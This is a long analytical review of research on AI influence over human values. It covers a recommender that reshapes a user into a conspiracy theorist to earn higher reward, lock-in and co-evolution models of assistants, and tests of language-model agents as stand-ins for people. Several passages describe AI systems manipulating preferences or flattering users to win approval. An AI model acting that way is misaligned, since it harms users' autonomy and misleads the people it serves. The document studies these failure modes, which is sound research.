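| Bob's judgement at each step | Shows conspiracy theories throughout | 800 |
| Bob's final judgement of all ten steps | Shows conspiracy theories throughout | 1,000 |
| Bob's initial judgement of all ten steps | Nothing | 0 |
| Approval from both versions of Bob, compared with doing nothing | Nothing | 0 |

Relying on Bob's final judgement makes things worse, because the AI is no longer penalised for the first step and would influence him even if it had only one step. Carroll and colleagues warn that training on human feedback, which also favours later judgements, may teach language models to win people over by flattering them or hiding information.

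Relying on Bob's initial judgement protects him here, but only because he starts out in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI keeps him that way, and if he recovers, it tries to make him one again. Regular retraining might not help, because Bob would keep saying he wants more conspiracy theories.

An AI that honours a person's initial preferences can also change them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he became one. An AI that follows his initial wishes encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, even though he is unhappy at every step once he is a poet.

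A developer might instead make the AI short-sighted, so it considers only the current step. This would protect Bob in his natural state, because the first step lowers the reward by 100. But a short-sighted recommender system may choose clickbait, which people enjoy at first but which later makes them lose trust in the recommendations. A system that looked further ahead would avoid clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues examine eight such objectives and find that each one either leads to undesirable influence in some case or makes the AI so cautious that it often does nothing. Requiring every version of a person to approve, for example, leaves the AI with nothing useful to do for Bob. They call their examples "proofs of existence of failure cases".

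The result doesn't depend heavily on the particular numbers. If Bob's loss at the first step were 1,000 instead of 100, an AI that maximises reward as he judges it at each step would still influence him whenever the period was longer than 11 steps. The paper also has a more general theorem about a permanent change from one reward function to another. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than any the AI could achieve without it, the AI always does best over a long enough period by causing the change, because the initial loss occurs only once and the benefit continues. Conversely, if Bob enjoyed conspiracy theories less than being left alone, this AI would leave him alone, so the examples don't show that optimising for preferences usually goes wrong.

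They also need a value judgement from outside the mathematics. The same numbers could describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves playing from then on. Most people would be glad that the teacher persisted. As Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, the same influence can seem desirable if the story changes but the model doesn't. The mathematics proves only that the AI would change Bob against his initial wishes. To conclude that this is unsafe, we must also judge that turning someone into a conspiracy theorist is bad for them.

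That premise is easy to accept, so the general claim fails. A developer can no longer say that a system is safe simply because it optimises for what users want. They would have to explain why their system differs from the one that influences Bob, for instance because it can't affect preferences much or because people can reliably recognise and reject such influence.

### Is a possibility worth knowing?

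In philosophy of science, a how-possibly explanation describes how something could come about, while a how-actually explanation identifies what really brought it about. Philosophers disagree about how much we learn from a how-possibly explanation when it comes from a very simple model.

Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, take a fairly favourable view. They distinguish "embedded" toy models, which belong to a well-confirmed theory, from "autonomous" ones, which stand on their own. Their example of an embedded model includes only the Sun and one planet. We can use Newtonian mechanics to add the pull of the other planets, so we know roughly how much error the simplification introduces. Such a model can help us understand how things actually work. They argue that some autonomous models are best seen as helping us understand how things could work.

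Their best-known autonomous model is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of people start at random places on a grid, and anyone moves if less than about 30% of their neighbours are of their own kind. Segregated areas soon form, although nobody in the model insists on living in one. The model shows that segregation can arise without strong prejudice, but it doesn't explain why any particular city is segregated. Many people in American cities want more than 30% of their neighbours to be like them, and discrimination in housing may have kept groups apart whatever they preferred.

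The models of human-AI co-evolution are autonomous too. Qiu and colleagues use Bayes' theorem, which is sound mathematics, but we have no well-confirmed theory that people change their minds this way. We also have no theory of how double counting combines with fact-checking, arguments between friends or competition between AI companies. If opinions became more uniform after people started using AI, double counting would be one of several possible causes.

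Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, doubt that possibilities of this kind are worth much. They borrow Paul Pfleiderer's caricature of a model of alcohol consumption that leaves out liver disease, drunk driving, lost jobs and every other harm, and keeps only the pleasant buzz. The model implies that people should drink during all their waking hours. It is a valid how-possibly explanation, but we learn nothing useful about drinking from it. Frey and Šešelja object that it doesn't help us work out what would happen if something in the real world were different. A highly simplified model may change so many things at once that nobody can tell which of them produced the result.

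This objection is convincing against models offered as explanations of real events, but it has less force against counterexamples. How useful a counterexample is depends on whether anyone was relying on the claim it refutes. Nobody claimed that constant drinking would be a bad idea even if it had no costs, so the alcohol model doesn't refute a claim anyone made. Standard alignment methods, however, do treat preferences as fixed, and the example of Bob shows that this can lead an AI to change people against their wishes. The lock-in theorem is useful to the extent that developers expect user feedback to correct an AI's errors over time.

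In later work, Šešelja takes a more generous view of simple models and describes how they can become more informative. *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models* (Šešelja, 2022) calls a how-possibly explanation "epistemically opaque" if we know that one thing could cause another but don't know under what conditions. A causal how-possibly explanation states these conditions, even if we don't yet know whether they hold in a particular case. New simple models usually start out opaque. Researchers can make them less opaque by checking how robust the result is and comparing the assumptions and results with real-world evidence.

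Šešelja's main example is a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which, as in the lock-in model, misleading early evidence does lasting damage. A group of scientists chooses between two hypotheses, one with a 0.5 chance of success in each test and the other with a 0.499 chance. In every round, each scientist tests the hypothesis that looks better to them and shares the results with their contacts. Groups in which everyone hears from everyone settle on the better hypothesis less often than groups in which each scientist hears from only two others. In a well-connected group, a run of unlucky results can lead everyone to abandon the better hypothesis at once, after which nobody tests it.

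Zollman had in mind the real case of stomach ulcer research. In the 1950s, researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers after a large study reported no bacteria in the stomach. They returned to it some 30 years later, after others had found the bacterium responsible. Zollman suggested that things might have gone better if fewer people had heard about the study.

Šešelja argues that from the original model alone, we could conclude only that too much communication might lead scientists to abandon a good hypothesis under some unknown conditions. Later studies found that the effect appears when the group is small, the data are sparse and the two hypotheses are hard to tell apart. It can disappear if scientists hesitate before switching, or if they learn something about one hypothesis by working on the other. Experiments with people found a similar pattern. In two of them, less connected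 groups solved problems better. In a third, where participants could use existing solutions and then keep searching for better ones, better connected groups did better.

The remaining explanation is narrower than the first and far more useful, because a research funder could check whether a given field meets the conditions. However, all this work may be unnecessary if the goal is only to show that something is possible. Šešelja notes that Mayo-Wilson and Zollman have defended this position, and agrees that even an opaque model can suggest hypotheses and inspire better models.

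By this standard, the lock-in theorem is already less opaque than most new simulations, because it has an explicit threshold. Lock-in also requires that trust survive the AI's mistakes, and that the AI learn from beliefs it has influenced without correcting for that influence. Researchers could study the first condition by letting people consult an AI that is confidently wrong about something they can observe for themselves, and measuring how quickly they stop believing the AI. Developers could study the second by tracing how much of the feedback they train on repeats what their own system had told users earlier.

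## Using a model to illustrate a mechanism

The lock-in theorem and the example of Bob show that AI can lead people astray under stated assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues instead illustrate a mechanism. In their model, the more strongly a personal assistant pulls users toward its picture of their values, the further those users fall behind when their circumstances change. The researchers' design advice depends on the effect having the same direction in real users.

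### A constant lag

Suppose that the best values $E$ keep moving at a constant speed $v$, as social norms might during a long period of technological change. After a while the user's values $V$ and the assistant's picture $M$ also move at speed $v$, each a fixed distance behind. With $w$ short for the user's learning weight $w_{learn}$, the assistant's equation then becomes

$$v = \lambda\,(V - M), \quad\text{so}\quad V - M = \frac{v}{\lambda}$$

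The assistant's picture therefore trails the user by $v/\lambda$, and it pulls the user back with a force of $\alpha$ times that distance. The user's own learning has to overcome this pull and still keep up the speed $v$:

$$v = -\frac{\alpha v}{\lambda} + w\,(E - V)$$

Solving for the distance between the best values and the user's values gives

$$E - V = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\,v = \frac{v}{w} + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{v}{w}$$

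The term $v/w$ is the lag that users would have without an assistant, because people need time to learn from experience. The other term is what the assistant adds. With $w = 0.05$, the lag is as follows:

| Influence strength $\alpha$ | AI learning rate $\lambda$ | User's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | $20v$ |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | $40v$ |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | $120v$ |
| 0.1 | 1 | $22v$ |

Since $v$ is the distance $E$ moves per step, a lag of $40v$ means that users hold the values that were best 40 steps ago. The paper doesn't specify how long a step lasts, so the 20 steps of lag the assistant adds at the default settings could be weeks or years.

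The added lag depends on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\lambda$, so doubling the assistant's learning rate reduces the lag exactly as much as halving its influence. At $\lambda = 1$, the assistant adopts the user's latest values at every step, and an influence of 0.1 adds only 2 steps of lag. In this model, the assistant's outdated picture of users holds them back, so a developer could update that picture more often without changing the assistant's influence. Tomašev and colleagues mention this solution but warn that very rapid updating could make a real system swing back and forth.

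The distance between the user and the assistant, $v/\lambda$, doesn't depend on $\alpha$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the assistant's picture is 10 steps behind the user whether the user is 20 steps behind the best values or 120. A developer who only checks how well the picture matches the user couldn't tell these two cases apart.

Tomašev and colleagues also prove that the total error rises with $\alpha$ at every positive value, and they conclude that no fixed influence strength avoids this added error. They derived their analytical results with Google's Gemini model and then verified them. The conclusion follows almost directly from what the model of co-evolution leaves out. The assistant has no information about $E$, so it can only pull users toward an older picture of their values. When a user delegates a task, the assistant acts on this older picture and does slightly worse than the user would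 have done. Influence has no benefits in the model to offset these harms, so zero influence was bound to come out best.

### Recovery from a shock

The researchers also simulated sudden changes. In one experiment, $E$ jumped by 0.8 in a random direction, and they counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Utility here falls with the squared distance between $E$ and the values that guide a person's actions. Recovery took longer when the influence was stronger. When the researchers also varied the AI's learning rate, recovery times rose sharply where $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ below 0.1.

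In a smaller experiment, a shock of size 1.5 occurs at step 30 of 150. A population with $\alpha = 0.1$ recovers quickly, but with $\alpha = 0.5$, people remain far from the new best values and keep using their assistants. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". It arises because people in their model use an assistant more the more closely its picture of values matches their own, even if both are badly out of date.

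The two equations show why strong influence makes the trap worse. If everything starts at 0 and $E$ jumps to 1, the distance between user and assistant peaks at about 0.18 when $\alpha = 0.1$ but only about 0.08 when $\alpha = 0.5$. So the users whom the assistant holds back most have the least reason to notice it. The paper adds that a flattering assistant could hide even the remaining mismatch.

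The paper describes the strongly influenced population as trapped, but its appendix proves that any displacement eventually dies away for all positive parameter values. The run ended only 120 steps after the shock. By then, according to the two equations, a user with $\alpha = 0.5$ would have covered about 63% of the distance, compared with 94% at $\alpha = 0.1$. Covering 90% would take 286 steps at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 98 at $\alpha = 0.1$. This is a long delay rather than lock-in in the usual sense, because these users still respond to changed conditions.

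As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose "adaptive alignment", in which the influence strength itself changes over time:

$$\dot{\alpha} = -\eta\,\alpha\,|V - E|^2 + \kappa\,(\alpha_{target} - \alpha)$$

The first term weakens the assistant's influence at rate $\eta$ while the user is far from $E$, and the second restores it to its normal level at rate $\kappa$ once the user is close to $E$. In a simulated shock, a fixed influence of 0.8 holds the user near the old values, while an adaptive influence lets the user move away from them. But if the assistant keeps learning slowly, its picture of the user stays near the old values and pulls the user back when the influence returns. The researchers largely solve this problem by also speeding up the assistant's learning after a shock.

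Both adjustments require the assistant to know how far the user is from $E$. The paper acknowledges that a real system would have to estimate this from indirect signals. That would be difficult, and an assistant that could do it could more simply tell the user what has changed.

### Changing one assumption at a time

If the mechanism is sound, more influence should still slow users down when the assumptions behind it change. Each row of the following table changes one assumption from the default settings, which give a lag of 40 steps with the assistant and 20 without it.

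| Assumption changed | User's lag in steps | Effect of stronger influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Longer lag |
| Users also move toward their neighbours' values | 40 on average | Longer lag |
| Users see their circumstances half through the assistant's picture | 90 | Longer lag |
| Half of the assistant's pull is toward current conditions | 15 | Shorter lag |
| The assistant repels users ($\alpha = -0.05$) | 10 | Shorter lag |

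The paper proves that neighbours make no difference to the average user as long as everyone faces the same conditions, because neighbours only redistribute values among themselves.

The result reverses when users are repelled by the assistant's picture of them. That picture always lags behind the user, so moving away from it pushes the user toward the values that suit the new conditions. After a sudden jump in $E$, these users get halfway to the target in 11 steps, compared with 14 without an assistant, and later overshoot it by about 8%. A developer who wanted to help them adapt would make the assistant more forceful.

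This version assumes that users back away even when the assistant is only slightly out of date. More plausibly, only distant views repel people, and the assistant never gets that far away during slow change. If the paper's default drift of 0.002 per step always ran in the same direction, the assistant would trail its user by 0.02. That is below a repulsion threshold of 0.25, so users would still move toward the assistant and the lag would stay at 40 steps. The lag would also stay at 40 steps if users ignored views more than 0.25 away, so the result holds under both rules when drift is slow.

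Whether users stop listening matters more after a shock. Suppose that $E$ jumps by 1 and users ignore the assistant whenever its picture is more than 0.1 from their own values. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they get halfway in 14 steps instead of 25, as quickly as they would without an assistant. They start listening again, and slow down, only when they are most of the way there. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the assistant's influence keeps their values so close to its picture that the distance never reaches 0.1, so they never ignore it and need 80 steps to get halfway. Ignoring outdated assistants thus protects people from weak influence but not strong.

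Tomašev and colleagues add a confidence limit in their appendix, but only for influence between people. The assistant's pull on people's values stays the same however outdated its picture of them is. It doesn't change even if people stop using the assistant, because the probability of use doesn't appear in the equation for their values.

The assumption that the assistant knows nothing about current conditions may be the least realistic one, since many assistants can search the web. Suppose that a share $q$ of the assistant's pull is toward $E$ and the rest is toward its picture of the user. The lag becomes

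$$E - V = \frac{1 + \alpha\,(1-q)/\lambda}{w + \alpha q}\,v$$

Stronger influence then speeds up adaptation whenever $q$ is greater than $w/(w+\lambda)$, a threshold that doesn't depend on $\alpha$. The threshold is one third at the default settings, so an assistant that uses half of its influence to tell people about the world as it is now helps them adapt, even though the other half pulls them toward their past.

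The paper considers only the opposite case, which it calls epistemic filtering. If half of users' view of their circumstances comes from the assistant's outdated picture, the lag rises to 90 steps, because they learn more slowly and the assistant's pull is effectively stronger. A developer would want to know which case is closer to their product before weakening an assistant's influence.

In another extension, the assistant partly follows fixed values chosen by its developer, as many commercial assistants do. This produces a permanent displacement instead of a lag. Suppose one group's best values are at 1, another's are at −1 and the developer's are at 0, and the assistant moves toward the developer's values as fast as it learns from its user. At the default settings, the groups end up at 0.5 and −0.5 even if conditions never change. Personal assistants can therefore make people more alike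 if the assistants all come from the same developer.

### The benchmark problem

These results describe how far users are from $E$. We can call that distance bad only if we also accept that users ought to be at $E$.

If conditions drift toward something harmful, the same lag protects people, because they would adopt the harmful values 20 steps later than they would without the assistant. The assistant only postpones the harm, since users end up moving as fast as $E$ does. The delay helps most if the harmful period is short or if others use the time to resist it. Adaptive alignment would remove this protection, because it weakens the assistant's influence whenever users are far from $E$.

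Tomašev and colleagues define $E$ as the values expected to yield the most utility under current conditions, and they say that utility could stand for happiness or for success in coordinating with others. These two goals can conflict. In an office where people begin to expect replies at night, an employee who comes to value being available at all hours may get on better with colleagues but be less happy. An assistant that keeps reminding the employee how much they used to value their evenings makes them less successful at coordination but perhaps happier. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no prescriptive ethical claims, but they recommend that assistants adapt, which depends on some view about which changes are worth making.

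Forecasters can check a weather model against thermometer readings, but there is no agreed way to measure which values are best. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes several rival views of what AI should align with, including the greatest happiness for the greatest number, principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal law, and human instructions. $E$ could be in a different place under each view. Lo and Zhao avoid the issue by defining alignment through behaviour and its consequences for reproduction. These are easier to count, but a population can grow while its members live badly.

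A different benchmark can also change which design is best. Tomašev and colleagues read their theorem as showing what goes wrong when an assistant considers only past selves. They cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that people whose values change should give some weight to their past, present and future selves. If past selves deserve some weight, the best position could be some way behind $E$. With a best position 30 steps behind, for example, an influence of 0.05 would put users exactly where they should be, while users without an assistant would change too quickly.

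The benchmark may also depend on the people it is meant to judge. In one extension of the model, institutions gradually adjust to what the population values, so $E$ moves toward the average user. If $E$ covers 5% of that distance per step, social change slows to half the speed it would have if institutions ignored what people value, and to one seventh with an assistant whose influence is 0.5. The paper's term for this is "double stagnation". Yet with that assistant, users would be only about 17 steps' worth of the original drift behind $E$, compared with 120 in the basic model, because $E$ now moves toward them. Judged by the distance to $E$, strong influence therefore appears far less harmful than in the basic model, although society changes much more slowly.

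A modeller can report that assistants with an outdated picture of their users slow down changes in values, without judging whether this is good or bad. Researchers could test this causal claim by tracking people's values over time. The conclusion that developers should weaken this influence also requires an argument that the changes being slowed are mostly good.

### Robustness analysis

Methodologists have a standard procedure for the kind of testing done above. Šešelja, in *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, describes its main parts, which a modeller might carry out in this order:

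1. Vary the numbers in the model and record where the result holds, disappears or reverses. This is sensitivity analysis.
2. Change the simplifying assumptions, such as the updating rule. This is derivational robustness analysis.
3. Build a structurally different model of the same process. This can take less work than changing every assumption separately.
4. Use evidence to work out which settings and assumptions fit the real case. A modeller can base the rules on established theories, measure the numbers that go into the model, and compare its output with what happened.

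The last step matters because the others rarely give a simple yes or no. If a result holds only when $\alpha$ is positive, we need to know whether real users move toward their assistants or away from them. A result that survives every test is more likely to apply in the real world.

A more detailed model still needs this work. A simple model has few parameters to vary, but testing its assumptions means building new versions. In a complex model, removing an assumption to see what happens may be easy, but there are too many parameters to vary them all. Šešelja therefore places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a model represents real cases. Frey and Šešelja argue that simple models of science could provide evidence for historical and philosophical hypotheses if they passed both sensitivity and derivational tests.

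Tomašev and colleagues did a good deal of sensitivity analysis, varying influence strength together with the AI's learning rate, the user's learning weight, social influence and random exploration. But most of their extensions add to the model and keep the linear pull toward the assistant's picture. They haven't tested that linear pull, the part of the updating rule their advice depends on most.

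### When less communication seemed to help

Philosophers of science have already gone through this process with Zollman's model of networked scientists in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007). In the model, less connected groups are more reliable but take longer to agree.

Zollman concluded that when accuracy matters most, "we should prefer communities made up of more isolated individuals". He also reported that different success rates would change the size of the effect but not the ranking of the networks.

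Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with many more settings, running each at least 10,000 times. They compared a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone's results, with a ring, in which each person sees the results of two others. With ten people, the ring's advantage in finding the better hypothesis fell below two percentage points when that hypothesis succeeded in 51% of tests and the other in 50%, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups and when people collected more data per round. In a group of 100, with success rates of 50.1% and 50%, the complete network found the better hypothesis in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

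In these simulations, the effect disappears at many settings but never reverses. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, it reverses when scientists often test the option they currently think is worse, so better connected groups do better. Advice to isolate scientists would waste time where the effect disappears, and would also make them less likely to succeed where it reverses. Connected groups also do better under a variety of conditions in a structurally different model that Šešelja describes, in which scientists explore arguments for and against rival theories.

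Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that we should be somewhat less confident that the effect is common in real science. They had put this more strongly in a 2016 preprint, calling less connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". They also point out that the remedy is odd, because it can help only when good data are scarce, yet it works by withholding data from people. Scientists could avoid premature agreement just as well if some kept testing the less popular theory, or if the field required more evidence before settling a question.

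The same applies to assistants. Even if an assistant's outdated picture of users does slow those users down, a developer could respond by weakening the assistant's influence, updating the picture, or giving users better information about current conditions. Showing that the mechanism exists does not establish which remedy is best, especially if the model includes only some of them.

The result also depends on how we define success. In Zollman's model, one option is objectively better. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* instead judges each scientist's success by that scientist's own standards. In this model, constant communication works best, and scientists should share every approach they discover, even those they consider worthless, because another scientist may find them useful. If people's values are more like these differing standards than like the success rate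 of a hypothesis, Zollman's original model is a poor guide to how people should share their values.

The ulcer research case that made Zollman's model famous has not held up well either. In *Agent-Based Modeling as a Philosophical Method*, Šešelja (2026) reports an analysis with Daniel Frey and Christian Straßer of the simulation runs most similar to the history of that research. In these runs, scientists reach the wrong consensus only after both hypotheses have had supporters for a long time. The degree of connection between scientists helps explain wrong consensus in general, but not in these runs. Historical research has since found that the usual account of the ulcer episode is wrong.

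The broader idea that has survived is that a group benefits if its members pursue different options for a while before they agree. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that many successful mechanisms work this way, including people's reluctance to switch, errors in communication and sparse networks. This principle is more robust than Zollman's original advice but less specific, since it doesn't settle whether to cut anyone's connections. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, now writes that even the question of whether more connections are good or bad has no unequivocal answer, but he is more optimistic about questions that specify the learning problem and the kind of community.

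### Models as training for intuition

The model can still be useful even though so much of the original advice disappears. Pesonen (2024) argues in *Highly idealized models of scientific inquiry as conceptual systems* that models like this mainly train people's concepts. Researchers who work with a model learn to anticipate its behaviour without calculating, and then start to see other things in the same terms, much as an experienced chess player recognises a type of position. Colleagues who never run the model can learn this way of thinking from diagrams and discussion.

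Pesonen divides the argument of a simulation study into four parts: a general template, the assumptions and numbers that adapt it to a topic, the conditions the researcher varies, and the resulting effect. Robustness tests usually vary the conditions, sometimes the assumptions, and rarely the template, even though part of the finding may come from the template. Zollman took his template from an economic model of how people learn from their neighbours, and his first study largely reproduced that model's results in a new setting.

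The lag in the DeepMind model has a similar origin. Engineers have long known that a simple control system follows a steadily moving target at a fixed distance, and Tomašev and colleagues cite an engineering textbook for this kind of test. Their new step was to describe a personal assistant as a moving average of its user's past values, which made some lag almost certain.

The trust trap suggests a check that developers might not otherwise think of. Close agreement between users and their assistant could mean that the assistant understands them, or that both are equally out of date, and user ratings alone may not distinguish the two. This would be worth investigating even if the equations were wrong.

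The risk is that people mistake the model's behavior for the world's. A developer who has come to think that assistants slow change may overlook those that inform or provoke people. Pesonen warns that a poorly fitting model can create a false sense of understanding, and that practical recommendations need separate arguments connecting the model to reality. Tomašev and colleagues also regard their equations as preparation for more detailed work, beginning with simulations in which language models play the people.

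## Whether language models can stand in for people

A simulation with language models needs no formula for how people change their minds. Each simulated person is a language model whose prompt describes a person and their beliefs. The model reads what the others have written, replies, and then states its view again. Any change in its view comes from the model's training and the wording of the prompt.

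Tomašev and colleagues want to use language-model agents alongside their equations rather than in place of them, mainly because the agents would need much more computation. Their default simulation of 1,000 users over 10,000 steps involves 10 million updates of users' values, which is quick if each update is a line of arithmetic. Language models would have to write at least 10 million responses for a single combination of settings. The researchers therefore suggest using equations to find the settings where problems are most likely, then simulating those cases in more depth with language models. For example, they could give agents flattering assistants to test whether flattery deepens the trust trap. Other simulations could give agents diverse cultural profiles or introduce a sudden change in social conditions.

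Simulations that use language can also include things the equations leave out. An assistant can explain what has changed or make a bad argument, and its user can object.

A weakness of this plan is that researchers would use the equations to choose which settings to simulate. They would focus on strong influence and slow learning, but if some users move away from their assistants, problems could arise at settings where the equations predict none. Researchers could guard against this by running a few language-model simulations at those settings too. Tomašev and colleagues add that no simulation can replace studies of how people respond to the technology.

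### A hundred agents and one authority

In the lock-in simulation by Qiu and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano plays all 100 agents and the authority they consult. The four topics come from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and include whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by staying on the US Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis.

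In each round, an agent tells the authority what it believes. The authority looks at beliefs from the group and chooses the one that best represents its own view. The agent then restates its belief in fewer than ten words. A larger model, GPT-4.1, places each belief on a scale from 0 to 1 between two opposite stances.

On all four topics, the agents ended up close together near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, they started in two camps with an average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all of them were around 0.9. On other topics, some agents reversed their position and others settled on a more hedged version of it. Qiu and colleagues report that agents converged on extreme views in all eight runs.

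This simulation still relies on an assumption about how agents update their views, but the assumption is in the prompt. The prompt includes each agent's level of trust in the authority, for example "high trust", and describes the authority as having expertise. It also includes instructions not to call the issue complex and to take an unambiguous stance. Someone who followed these instructions would tend to adopt the authority's view and state it firmly.

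The simulation therefore can't show whether people would trust an AI enough for lock-in to occur. It also doesn't test the lock-in theorem, because the agents receive no new evidence about the topic and nobody knows what number corresponds to "high trust".

### Why the agents ended up at the extremes

The agents' final position is harder to explain than their agreement. If the authority had only reported the average and the agents had moved toward it, the Ginsburg group would have stayed around 0.5, so something else must have moved the average to 0.9.

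One candidate is the language model's own opinion. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents discuss 12 topics for five rounds, using six different models. They then fitted a formula to the changes in opinion. Without its smaller terms and the fading of each effect over time, the formula for the first agent is

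$$\Delta x_1 = a\,(x_2 - x_1) + \beta\,(b - x_1)$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two agents' opinions, $a$ is how strongly they influence each other, $b$ is the position the language model drifts toward on that topic, and $\beta$ is the rate of drift. The second agent follows the same rule with $x_1$ and $x_2$ swapped.

When we average the two agents' opinions, the influence terms cancel, because whatever one agent gives up the other gains. The average $m$ then changes by

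$$\Delta m = \beta\,(b - m)$$

Talking to each other brings the agents closer together, but only the model's own leaning can move their average. Suppose they start at −2 and 1 on a scale from −2 to 2, with $b = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$. After one round, their average rises from −0.5 to 0.1, the same as if they had ignored each other.

In most of the six models, this leaning had a larger effect than the discussion. It largely matched the opinion the model gave when asked alone, and most of the movement happened in the first one or two rounds. The models differed, though, and two agents played by Grok 4.1 hardly came closer together. When Brockers and colleagues trained one model further on climate messages from Telegram, its leaning moved toward the opinions in those messages.

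GPT-4.1-nano was not among the six models, so we don't know how much its own opinion contributed to the lock-in simulation. The authority may also have favoured whichever view was more common, and the demand for an unambiguous stance could have pushed agents toward the extremes. In a transcript from the paper, an agent who thinks Ginsburg's pride damaged her legacy consults the authority, which replies that her decision showed resilience and dedication. Three of the five group beliefs the authority was shown defended her, so it could have been following the majority or stating its own opinion.

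Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating each topic with the starting opinions mirrored. If the group ended up on the same side again, the likely cause would be the model's own bias, and if it switched sides, the likely cause would be majority-following. Developers might reduce majority-following by making the model learn less from user feedback, but that wouldn't correct a bias it already had.

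### Forty-eight agents with different expertise

*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, July 2026) varies the agents more systematically. The study placed 48 agents in a simulated social network, where each saw a summary of its neighbours' views. It involved no people, and "coevolution" here means that the agents' beliefs change together. Over ten rounds, the agents judged 20 statements about which drugs treat which conditions, some true and some false. All the agents ran on models of the same size from Meta's Llama-3 family, and some of the models had extra training in a field such as medicine, chemistry or mathematics.

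The researchers compared four populations:

1. Every agent uses the same general model and has the same role.
2. Every agent uses the same general model, but their roles differ, so one is a "chemist" and another a "mathematician".
3. The agents use a mixture of general and specialist models, with roles assigned at random.
4. The agents use the same kind of mixture, but each role matches the model's training.

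With 32 networks and 20 statements for each population, this came to 2,560 runs.

Giving identical models different roles roughly doubled the agents' average change in belief per round, from 0.03 to 0.06 or 0.07 depending on the type of network, but much of this change was back and forth. Consensus, the share of agents that hold the most common view, rose by only 0.03 or 0.04.

Mixing in specialist models had a much larger effect, raising consensus by 0.17 or 0.19. The difference from the second population was 1.41 standard deviations. Matching roles to training made no detectable difference on average.

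Part of the contrast comes from the starting points. Identical agents with identical roles agree completely before they interact, so their consensus can't rise, and 65% of the runs with different roles also began in full agreement. The specialist populations began with a consensus of about 0.70. Still, the comparison clearly shows that giving 48 copies of one model different job titles doesn't make them a diverse population. This is a problem for single-model simulations of diversity loss, because much of the diversity may be missing from the start.

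Savcisens and colleagues also tested whether simple opinion models could reproduce their results. They fitted a rule that predicts an agent's next view from its current view and the share of the whole population holding each view. When they ran this rule on its own, it reproduced the path of consensus with 92% to 93% fidelity in the populations with specialists and random or matched roles, and 95% or more in the others. Knowing which model a particular agent used also helped predict its final view.

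A short formula can capture most of the group outcome even when no one wrote a formula into the agents. This offers some support for starting with equations, at least for outcomes like consensus. But the formula describes Llama-3 agents, and Savcisens and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about human behaviour or using them to support policies that affect people.

### Comparing agents with people

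Until recently, few researchers checked whether simulated groups behave like real ones. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers that simulate interacting people with language models. Fifteen used only subjective validation, such as a judgement that the agents seemed believable. Another seven had some objective evidence but relied mainly on subjective checks. In some studies, another language model did the judging. Most papers reported a single run, and none included the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg considered necessary. Their search ended in March 2025, so the review doesn't cover more recent work.

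Believability is a poor test of whether language models can stand in for people, because an agent can write exactly like a person and still change its opinions far too easily. One of the reviewed studies simulated the herd effect on Reddit, in which an early like or dislike influences later votes, and found the effect was stronger among agents than among people.

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides a much better test. The researchers collected discussions among 2,788 people in the US, in 697 groups of four. Each person privately rated their agreement with a controversial statement from 1 to 6, talked to each of the other three in turn, and then rated it again. The researchers built a simulated twin of each participant from their demographic details, initial opinion and first public post, and let the twins continue the discussion among themselves.

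They measured agreement by how much the standard deviation of opinions within a group changed. Results for private opinions, with the model Llama-3.1-8B playing the twins, were as follows:

| Group | Change in the spread of private opinions |
|---|---|
| People | −0.10 |
| Twins without extra training | −0.34 |
| Twins after fine-tuning on human discussions | −0.06 |

The untrained twins converged more than three times as much as the people did. They also responded too strongly to their partners' views. For example, one participant distrusted the mainstream news throughout. The untrained twin wrote that it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale, while the fine-tuned twin continued to express distrust.

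Differences of this size could greatly affect the results of a long simulation. Suppose opinions start with a standard deviation of 1.5 and each group loses a fixed share of its remaining spread in every session. After ten sessions, people would keep half of their original spread, fine-tuned twins two thirds, and untrained twins 8%. A simulation of lock-in with untrained twins could therefore produce near-complete agreement where people would still disagree widely.

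The fine-tuned result is encouraging because Chuang and colleagues tested it on groups and topics outside the training data, and two other small models also improved. The twins still made errors in predicting how individuals would change their views, and they did worse when responding to their own simulated conversation than when they could see the real one. The participants were also strangers talking to one another for less than half an hour, so the study doesn't show how people respond to an AI they have used for months and may regard as an expert.

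Language models would also need to match how much people vary, not just their average change. *Position: LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* argues that language models tend to act as an "average persona", which limits how well they can represent a varied population. The people in *DEBATE* were more likely than the untrained twins to stay at the ends of the scale. These stubborn people matter most in a study of value lock-in because they may keep an unpopular view alive until others have reason to return to it.

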